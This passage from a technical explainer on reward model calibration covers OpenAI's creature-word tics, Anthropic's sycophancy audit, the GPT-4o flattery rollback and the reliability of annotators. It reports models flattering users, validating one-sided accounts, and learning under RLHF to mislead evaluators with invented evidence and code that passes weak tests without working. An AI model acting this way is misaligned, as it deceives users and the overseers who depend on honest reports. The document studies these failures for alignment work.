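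### Deciding which mentions count

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data of the next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, propose two measures that would separate these cases. For each model, language and kind of conversation, a developer computes

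incidence = responses that contain the pattern / all responses

unwarranted incidence = responses in which the pattern is out of place / all responses

Suppose that 3% of biology answers mention frogs, nearly always because the user asked about amphibians, and 1% of coding answers mention them for no reason. The problem is in the coding answers, even though they mention frogs less often. Measuring how often a mention is unwarranted requires someone to read the responses in context, and Wu and colleagues recommend reporting how often the readers agree. They also recommend comparing the assistant's responses with human writing for a similar purpose and adjusting for length, since a longer response is more likely to contain any given word.

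### When a habit spreads to other contexts

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. It tracked the words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without that prompt as in samples with it. The same network produces all the responses, so training that makes a phrase more likely in one context can make it more likely in others.

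Developers fine-tune models on responses that earlier models wrote, which can reinforce the habit. If some of those responses mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them without any reward. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant.

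This spread makes it harder to find the source by dividing traffic into contexts. Let R be the rate of mentions in Nerdy responses and r the rate elsewhere. Nerdy's over-representation is then

R / (0.025 × R + 0.975 × r)

With R = 78 and r = 1, this gives the factor of 27 above. If r, the rate elsewhere, rose to 10 while R stayed the same, total mentions would quadruple, but the over-representation would fall to 7. The problem would affect far more people and be much less visible as a difference between contexts. If r reached 78, the over-representation would be 1, and clustering would not reveal the problem.

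If both rates double, the over-representation stays at 27, so a developer who only compares contexts with each other will not notice the increase. The developer also needs to compare each context with its own past. Outside researchers who do the same must record dates as well as model names. Wu and colleagues note that Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model in September 2026 without changing the name developers use to call it.

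In production, mentions did not grow proportionally between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They rose about fortyfold for Nerdy but only 1.6-fold for the default personality. The training samples may have differed from real conversations, and the two comparisons may cover different periods. The habit did appear in ordinary conversations too, but it is somewhat uncertain how much of it there came from the Nerdy reward.

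Clusters of deployment data show where a behaviour appears, which may not be where a reward encouraged it. A developer with only GPT-5.5's traffic would find no Nerdy conversations, and might suspect the rewards for whichever context now had the most mentions of goblins. To find the source, the developer would have to compare reward scores by training task, including tasks for removed features, and search the fine-tuning data for the same words.

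### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures how often one named behaviour, sycophancy, occurs in each context. Using Clio, the researchers sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. They then used a classifier to pick out the 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

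They sorted the conversations by their most prominent topic into nine fixed domains, which covered 98% of them. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly.

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, in 25% of those about relationships and in 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, it sometimes agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. It also helped people find romantic meaning in ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

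Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they contributed 0.12 × 25 = 3 percentage points of the 9% overall rate, or about a third of all the sycophantic conversations. The rate in the other eight domains together was about 7%. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that domain had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Spirituality had a higher rate but fewer sycophantic conversations, so it must have made up less than 8% of all conversations.

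Sampling error is too small to explain the gap. With about 4,500 relationship conversations, the 25% rate has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. Grader errors are a greater concern, especially if they differ by domain. For example, a grader that treated respect for someone's faith as excessive agreement would inflate the rate for spirituality. The researchers checked a small number of the grader's verdicts by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

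### How much pushback explains

Anthropic looked into why relationship conversations stood out and found that people pushed back against Claude in 21% of them, compared with 15% on average in the other domains. Across all domains, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

More frequent pushback accounts for very little of the gap, however. If sycophancy rose from 9% to 18% with pushback in every domain, six extra points of pushback would add

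(21% − 15%) × (18% − 9%) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

to the rate for relationships. The actual difference from the other domains is about 18 points. Pushback may have a much stronger effect in relationship conversations than the average suggests, or Claude may agree too readily there even when nobody objects. Anthropic also thinks that hearing only one side of a story makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral.

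The grader's criteria also weaken the comparison between 18% and 9%. One criterion was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, which Claude can fail only if someone challenges it. Conversations with pushback can therefore count as sycophantic in one more way than conversations without it.

### Retraining on relationship advice

The researchers identified ways people pushed back before Claude gave in, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to build synthetic conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two responses to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

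Anthropic tested its new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. Each new model wrote the next response with the earlier replies presented as its own, which made it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance about half as often as Claude Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell across all domains combined, both for Opus 4.7 and for another new model, Claude Mythos Preview.

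In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had changed its answer after the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

The researchers chose difficult conversations, so halving the rate on them does not mean that the 25% rate in ordinary relationship conversations also halved. Choosing conversations because a model failed on them earlier can also exaggerate an improvement. If a model gives in 50% of the time, a set made up only of its failures shows a rate of 100%, and new responses from the same model would bring that down to 50% without any retraining. A fair comparison therefore requires new responses from the older model too.

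Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot say how much the new data contributed, because many things change between model generations and it has no version trained without that data. Claude's users are not a representative sample of the population, and transcripts do not show what people did with the advice. If the synthetic conversations did cause the improvement in other domains, this would be the same kind of spread that OpenAI saw with goblins, but with a desirable effect.

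Later audits do not show whether sycophancy still stands out in conversations about relationships. Wu and colleagues report Anthropic's average sycophancy scores for two more recent models, 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Each score pools results from about 4,000 automated investigations, so it does not isolate conversations about relationships.

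### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year before these two studies, OpenAI released a sycophantic model after its usual tests had gone well. The company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

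OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

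A small invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose that a flattering answer gets a total reward 0.4 lower than a frank one, and that two changes each raise its relative score by 0.3. At β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives these effects:

| Training | Reward difference | Odds of the flattering answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | −0.4 | 0.02 |
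| Either change alone | −0.1 | 0.37 |
| Both changes | +0.2 | 7.4 |

With either change alone, training still discourages flattery. With both, it strongly encourages it.

OpenAI's reviewers had several chances to notice the update's sycophancy before launch. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed test sets, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to different versions, the small number of users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, but none of its evaluations before release measured sycophancy. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

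The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because the two relied on similar evidence. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses, and patterns of use. If people tend to approve of flattery, a reward based on their ratings will encourage it, and a test based on their ratings will count it as an improvement. The offline evaluations did not depend on users' reactions, but they did not measure the behaviour that had changed.

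Dividing the A/B test by context might not have revealed the problem. Suppose the update raised approval from 80% to 81% in coding and from 70% to 78% in relationship advice, because people enjoyed hearing that they were right. Relationship advice would look like the area where the update helped most. In experiments with 2,405 participants, Wu and colleagues found that people preferred and trusted assistants that validated them, although the validation made them less willing to repair a conflict. To find the problem, a developer would have to measure sycophancy separately from approval in each context.

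OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and acknowledged that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users in every context. In its longer account, it added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which means the mix of contexts had changed since OpenAI designed its tests.

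### Changes to review before release

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release review and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to announcing even subtle updates and their known limitations.

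These measures would probably have caught the same failure if it had recurred, but the goblins that appeared later that year were a different failure. A test for sycophancy does not measure how often a model mentions creatures, and a few goblins in isolated answers would not have seemed like a reason to stop a launch.

Simulating deployment depends less on anticipating the fault. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, researchers have a candidate model respond to conversations from earlier production traffic. They search the responses for unexpected misbehaviour and estimate how often each kind will occur after release. They tested the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, and for GPT-5.4 they made the predictions without knowing the outcome. The estimates were informative, and better than those from production conversations chosen for being adversarial.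 It is still difficult to simulate tool results realistically.

A developer could calculate the predicted rates separately for each context. But in a saved conversation, the user is replying to the old model. If the new model writes only one response, the developer can't see how it would behave when the user objects, which is when Anthropic found more sycophancy.

### From uneven behaviour to a faulty reward

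A policy can behave differently in two contexts even if the reward treats them identically. Suppose that, before reinforcement learning, a policy agrees too much in 48% of relationship conversations and 17% of others, and that a reward model scores excessive agreement 0.1 lower than a frank answer in both. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of excessive agreement by exp(−1), or 0.37, which lowers the rates to 25% and 7%. These are close to the rates in Anthropic's study, yet in the example the difference between them comes entirely from the starting policy.

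Conversely, a reward model might overvalue agreement in one context while the policy behaves the same in all of them, because the policy's initial tendencies offset the error in that context. The policy's behaviour can therefore help a developer decide where to collect labels, but it is a poor measure of the reward model's calibration.

| Case | Contexts compared | Published evidence about the reward | Explanations still open |
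|---|---|---|---|
| Creature words | Personalities | Scores of outputs for the same task, with and without the words | The reward favoured playfulness in general, or users liked the creatures |
| Personal guidance | Nine domains | None | Habits from earlier training, one-sided accounts, grader errors |
| GPT-4o update | None | The behaviour changed after an update that altered the rewards | Other changes in the same update |

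The GPT-4o rollback is strong evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but it reversed every change at once. To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it, keeping everything else fixed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

For personal guidance, Anthropic could use its training rewards to score the same pairs of frank and overly agreeable replies that its grader compares. If the rewards favoured agreement more in relationship conversations than in career advice, and people's judgements of the same pairs did not, the reward would be a plausible source of the uneven behaviour. If the rewards favoured frankness equally in both domains, the developer should look instead at what the policy learned before reinforcement learning.

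## What human labels can and cannot validate

The checks for miscalibration all compare a reward model with people's choices, so any problem with those choices affects the checks. Annotators disagree, sometimes only because they were careless. They may have information about the user that the reward model lacks. They can also make the same mistakes as the model, and they usually judge a response before anyone has acted on it.

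### Disagreement and noise

Annotator agreement limits how often even a perfect reward model can match a single annotator's choice. If annotators agree 70% of the time, the formula given earlier, ½ × (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)), puts the limit at about 82%.

Recent studies report agreement rates close to 70%, varying somewhat by domain. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), volunteers judged answers to engineering and cooking questions for helpfulness. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared long research reports. The last column applies the formula to each agreement rate.

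| What people compared | Agreement | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about engineering | 69% | 81% |
| Answers about cooking | 77% | 87% |
| Research reports, all topics | 71% | 83% |
| Research reports on law | about 75% | 85% |
| Research reports on the arts | about 67% | 79% |

The rates for law and the arts are converted from the published kappa values of 0.503 and 0.348, which measure agreement beyond chance. The conversion assumes that chance agreement is 50%.

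The engineering and cooking figures come from only 60 items each, so an 8-point gap between domains could easily be chance. Agreement also depends on how close the responses are in quality. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept the best two for each query, which makes the choice hard in every topic. A developer who compares agreement between contexts should use pairs of similar difficulty.

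Lv and colleagues' 71.4% agreement rate is how often two experts choose the same report. They treat it as the upper bound on a model's accuracy, but a model that always picked the report most experts prefer could match a single expert up to 83% of the time. Their final labels are majority votes of at least three experts, and the same model could match a majority of three up to 92% of the time.

Low agreement doesn't make a reward model miscalibrated, because the model can predict a probability closer to 50%. But careless labels can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose that people who read carefully prefer the higher-scoring response 80% of the time in two contexts, and the reward model predicts 80% in both. If a share g of the labels are random guesses, the measured rate is

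measured rate = (1 − g) × 80% + g × 50%

| Context | Guesses | Measured rate | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5% | 78.5% | 1.5 points |
| Tax law | 30% | 71% | 9 points |

A per-context regression would give a slope of about 0.65 for tax law, and a developer who rescaled the tax law scores would make a correct model worse.

Guessing can't be distinguished from real disagreement by the measured rate alone, because a 71 to 29 split in opinion produces the same labels. Asking the same people again some weeks later can help. If their opinions are stable and nobody guesses, they will all repeat their choices. If 30% of labels are guesses, they will repeat their choices only about 75% of the time (0.7² + (1 − 0.7²) × 0.5).

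### Disagreement that isn't noise

Much of the disagreement in preference data is real. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two data sets in which several people labelled each pair of responses. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs to find the causes of disagreement, and a pair could have more than one.

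| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

These causes vary by context. Taste will matter more in creative writing, and errors more in mathematics. Reward models should predict probabilities closer to 50% for pairs that divide people, but Zhang and colleagues found that they were often about as decisive on those pairs as on pairs with high agreement.

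The results for ties are the clearest evidence of overconfidence. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, one leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, gave its preferred response an average probability of 76%. Each pair had four annotators, so at least three chose a tie. If a tie counts as half a vote for each response, the preferred response can get at most 2.5 of the 4 votes, or 62.5%. The model was therefore overconfident on average, however the remaining annotators voted.

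The common practice of training on majority votes may be part of the cause. If 70% of people prefer a response, a majority of three annotators will favour it 78% of the time. A reward model that fits the majority labels perfectly will therefore predict 78%, which is 8 points too high for individual users. When Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on all the individual MultiPref labels instead, average confidence fell from 79% to 67% on pairs with high agreement and from 66% to 58% on ties. The models still failed to distinguish divisive pairs from those that annotators agreed on.

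A developer should decide whether the reward model's predictions refer to one user's choice or to a majority vote, and use the same kind of label in every context. If some contexts have one label per pair and others have a majority vote of three labels, the same model can look calibrated in one group and miscalibrated in the other.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Disagreement often comes from hidden context, such as who the user is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved how ordinary preference training combines the labels of people in different situations. It ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory:

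Borda count of A = average probability that people prefer A to another response

The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each response any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of an assistant for college applicants. An invented version of it has three answers to a question about applying:

- Answer A gives only essay advice.
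- Answer B gives essay advice and mentions the Pell Grant, which is US financial aid for low-income students.
- Answer C explains only the grant.

High-income students, who make up 60% of users, prefer A to B and B to C. Low-income students prefer B to C and C to A. The reward model does not receive students' income as an input.

| Pair | Students who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
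|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The Borda counts are 0.6 for A, (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. The reward model therefore scores B highest, even though most students prefer A to B. No three scores can reproduce all three rates under the Bradley-Terry formula, so the predictions in the table are the best fit it allows, and more labels would not improve them.

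The other responses in the training data affect the model's predictions. Without answer C, the model would correctly predict 60% for A over B. Two contexts with the same kinds of user could therefore have different errors just because the policy generated different alternatives in each. Most real prompts have only two labelled responses, so the effect would have to come from what the model learns across similar prompts.

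The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the high-income students claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

In this example, B may well be the best answer overall, but comparisons can't show that because they don't record how much each person benefits. Suppose instead that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the 20% with low incomes gain 10. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. If low-income users gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4. In both cases, 20% of users choose the answer that mentions the grant, so the labels are identical.

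Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by average benefit, even with unlimited data. However, if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, ordinary preference training does rank them by average benefit under mild conditions.

Asking people to rate each response would supply some of the missing information, and fitting a model to the ratings by least squares recovers their average. But ratings only help if a given rating means the same thing to everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

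### Measuring the effect of hidden context

Distributional preference learning (DPL) gives each response a range of possible scores, to represent how its value varies with the hidden context. In the simpler of two versions, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

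The measure of hidden context is

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average σ²)

An r² of 1 means that the text of the prompt and response completely determines the score. A lower value means that more of the variation comes from something outside the model's input.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on Anthropic's public preference data. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one half of the data and the more harmless response in the other. A model trained on both halves doesn't receive the annotators' instruction as input, so the instruction is hidden context. With the simpler version of DPL, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the combined data. With the categorical version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

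They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the model scores a harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions of DPL use the 1st percentile of each response's range of scores instead of the mean.

| Model and training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
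|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, both, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Distributional preference learning (DPL) did worse than the ordinary reward model until it used cautious scores, which come from the low end of each answer's range of possible scores. Cautious scores help because a harmful but helpful answer scores well under the helpfulness instruction and badly under the harmlessness instruction, so its range is wide and its cautious score is very low. The test covers only how the models score existing answers, and doesn't include a policy trained on the cautious scores.

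A developer could compute r² in each context and, where it is low, ask annotators what they assumed about the user, since DPL can't identify those assumptions. DPL also treats careless mistakes as another kind of hidden context, so a low r² could mean that people want different things or that the labels are noisy.

The estimated ranges also depend on the model's assumptions. A 70% preference rate for a single pair fits a difference in means of 0.52 with a combined standard deviation of 1 as well as it fits a difference of 1.05 with a standard deviation of 2. Distinguishing between these requires comparisons of the same or similar responses with many others.

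Zhang and colleagues developed their own distributional reward models, which learned from every annotator's label. These models beat standard reward models by 0.16 AUROC at telling divisive pairs from those annotators agreed on. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

### Errors that annotators share with the model

If annotators prefer confident answers and the reward model learns the same preference, it will look calibrated against their labels. Training with that reward model can then make the policy more likely to give convincing but wrong answers.

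*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens by training small language models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve hard coding problems.

Each question-answering policy was trained with one of two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes or one trained on human judgements of arguments for answers. In the programming task, a program got the reward if it passed the two simplest unit tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

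People then judged the answers without knowing whether they came from the model before or after training. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The last column covers problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
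| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The question-answering models learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for.

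A developer who compared the programming reward only with human verdicts would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts. But human verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with whether a program worked.

The experiment made errors easy to miss. Evaluators worked under time limits, and on the question-answering task they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training. Experts with unlimited time would probably have found more mistakes. But preference labels often come from people in a hurry, and current assistants are given much harder tasks than these 7-billion-parameter models were.

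High agreement between annotators does not rule out shared error. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), linguists in training marked evaluative language in texts from several domains. They agreed with each other most on entertainment texts, where their agreement with a senior researcher was among the lowest of any domain. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) had an expert do a blind comparison of thematic labels that people and language models gave the same texts. The expert preferred each side about equally often overall, but endorsed the language models' labels more often for several themes on which the human coders agreed well with each other.

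These tasks differ from choosing between two responses, and each comparison relied on one expert. They still show that annotators can agree strongly in a context where they make the same mistake. In that case, the limit from the agreement formula shows only how well a model can match popular opinion, which may be wrong.

### Expert review and checking tools

One remedy is to use more qualified annotators where errors are hard to see. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required a relevant degree for pairs about science and mathematics, software engineering experience for pairs about code, and fluency in the language for pairs not in English. Experts are most useful for factual questions. An accountant can tell whether tax advice is correct, but has no special insight into whether a particular user wanted a short answer.

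Another option is to give the judge tools, as Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) did in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* Their system adds web search and code execution to a language model judge. It first decides which tools suit a pair of responses. For a factual text, it separates the claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. For code, it runs the program and can write extra tests. A language model chooses a response after seeing the results. If no tool seems useful, the ordinary judge decides.

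The researchers tested it on pairs with a known correct choice. The table shows how often two of the ordinary judges chose correctly. One uses a simple prompt, and the other, ArenaHard, uses much longer instructions.

| Task | Ordinary judge | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual texts, GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual texts, ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming, GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
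| Hard programming, ArenaHard | 38% | 72% |

Non-expert annotators chose the more accurate of two long texts 77% of the time when they did not call it a tie. The best systems with tools did better, although the test was somewhat artificial because the researchers had inserted the factual errors into one text of each pair.

The tools did not always help. On 116 hard mathematics problems, ArenaHard without tools beat every version with them. Agreement with the correct choice was around 56%, and with so few problems, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. On another set of mathematics problems, the tools improved on ArenaHard. On simple programming tasks, where the better ordinary judges were already right more than 97% of the time, adding tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. The researchers suggest that running code added noise. For general conversation and safety, the loss was at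 most about 2 points.

Findeis and colleagues also read 30 cases from these general tests where the system failed. In 9 of them it had chosen the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the correct response was a safety refusal. In 18, the judge was wrong with or without tools.

A developer should therefore test a tool in each context before trusting its results there. Tools also can only check things that have a verifiable answer. Findeis and colleagues mainly used pairs on which experts agree, and they note that the goal is less clear when experts disagree.

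Even an objective test can be too weak. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the policy learned to pass the two unit tests with programs that did not work.

### Approval now and regret later

Even an annotator who makes no factual mistakes may approve of a response and regret it later. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Clio to study cases in which the assistant might undermine a person's judgement by confirming false beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over personal decisions, for example by scripting messages to a partner.

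Claude Opus 4.5 rated the severity of each risk on a four-level scale, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating. The most common kind of severe case, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and less than 1% of those about software.

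A random validation set would probably miss the severe cases. Among 384 randomly chosen conversations, a developer would expect about 0.3 with severe distortion of beliefs (384 × 0.00076). A sample of 384 conversations about relationships and lifestyle would include about 31 with a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

Sharma and colleagues then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs up than the overall average. This was true for all three kinds of risk and consistent across domains.

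The ratings were different when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. The share of thumbs up was below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. Some of them regretted sending a message that Claude had written. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, probably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

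A reward model that learns from immediate approval can be calibrated against those labels but miscalibrated against users' later judgments. Suppose 70% of users prefer a reply that writes a confrontational message for them over one that helps them think, but only 40% would make the same choice a month later. A reward model that predicts 70% is calibrated against the first set of labels and 30 percentage points too high for the second.

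The evidence for such a reversal is indirect. A rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. The people who showed signs of regret are also different people from those who only faced a risk, so the study doesn't show individuals changing their minds. Anthropic's summary of the research says that users who give feedback may not be representative and probably rate unusually good or bad conversations more often. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may genuinely want to defer to an assistant in some matters.

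Asking a sample of users again after a few weeks would test for regret directly, although those who reply may differ from those who don't. It would still miss false beliefs that users continue to hold, and detecting those requires checking the facts.

### A preference model under selection

Sharma and colleagues also ran one of the few published tests of this kind on a company's own preference model. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to undermine the user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each. A grader, also based on Opus 4.5, classified which responses were disempowering, for example because they gave a direct verdict on a moral question that the user had asked Claude to decide.

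The researchers then selected the highest-scoring of N responses, with N up to 32. Disempowering responses would become more common as N grew if the preference model favoured them, and rarer if it penalised them, but their rate changed little. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, sometimes gave the highest score to a disempowering response when a better one was available, but it did not favour such responses as strongly as the user ratings would suggest.

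The published curve pools all the prompts, so opposite errors in different contexts, such as relationships and health, could cancel out. A developer would need to plot the rate separately for each context. The researchers also found that their grader sometimes classified very similar responses differently, which makes any real effect harder to detect.

The test measures what the preference model rewards but includes no human choices between the same responses, so it can't show whether the model is calibrated.

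### Language model judges as the reference

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many of the studies described so far used a language model as the judge. Its judgments can be close to people's. On the engineering and cooking answers, the judge agreed with individual annotators 62 to 80% of the time, which was within the range of agreement between people. In *TaP* (2025), annotators who compared responses to 300 prompts agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, and language models agreed with people at a similar or higher rate, up to 90%.

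The language-model judges in *TaP* agreed more than 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, that would imply that each judge picks the better response about 95% of the time. But judges with similar training data can make the same mistakes, in which case high agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

People and language models can differ most on matters of taste. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had both identify the reasons readers gave for their literary preferences. Language models agreed with each other more than people did on whether a reason concerned novelty, with a kappa of 0.47 compared with 0.27. *Frankentext* (2025) compared stories in pairs, and a language model's choices correlated with people's at about 0.41 for plot and creativity but only 0.22 for development.

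Findeis and colleagues found a clear case of shared error in the hard programming test. Every ordinary judge chose the correct program only 26 to 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. GPT-4 had written the wrong programs, and the judges were also GPT models. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may favour text like their own. A majority vote of these judges would probably have been wrong too. Measured against ArenaHard's choices, a reward model that always chose the correct program would have appeared to be right only 38% of the time.

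The number of independent opinions in a panel of judges falls quickly when their errors are correlated. If n judges have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5. The formula covers only random errors, and no number of judges removes a bias that they all have.

The judge's accuracy also depends on its prompt. On long factual texts, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time with the simple prompt and 78% with ArenaHard's instructions. A developer who changed the judge's prompt between two audits could mistake the resulting difference for a change in the reward model.

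Judges are safer when a developer corrects them with human labels from the same context:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all pairs + average of (human label − judge's label) on the pairs with both

In an invented example, the judge agrees with the reward model on 75% of 5,000 pairs about relationship advice. People label 200 of these pairs, chosen at random. Only the judge agrees with the reward model on 36 of them, and only the person does on 8. The correction is (8 − 36) / 200 = −14 percentage points, so the corrected agreement rate is 61%.

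This correction removes the judge's average bias relative to people in that context, but saves few human labels. The corrected rate has a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human labels alone. The correction saves more labels if the judge agrees with people more often, and giving the judge's labels less weight can also help. A correction from another context could make the estimate worse, because the judge's bias may be different there. Correcting the rate also can't remove errors that people and the judge share.

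### What to record in a validation set

A validation set should record exactly what the annotators saw, including earlier turns of the conversation, the system prompt and their instructions. It should also record whether they had tools, help from experts or a time limit. Instructions can differ by context. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, people who compared code had to consider whether it contained enough comments, and people who compared responses in other languages had to penalise a reply in the wrong language. A developer who loses track of the instructions may mistake a difference in them for a difference in what users want.

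Each annotator's label should be kept separate, with an anonymous identifier and any relevant qualifications, and annotators should be able to choose a tie. A majority vote alone doesn't show whether annotators agreed or were divided. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues could study those pairs only because they obtained the individual annotations.

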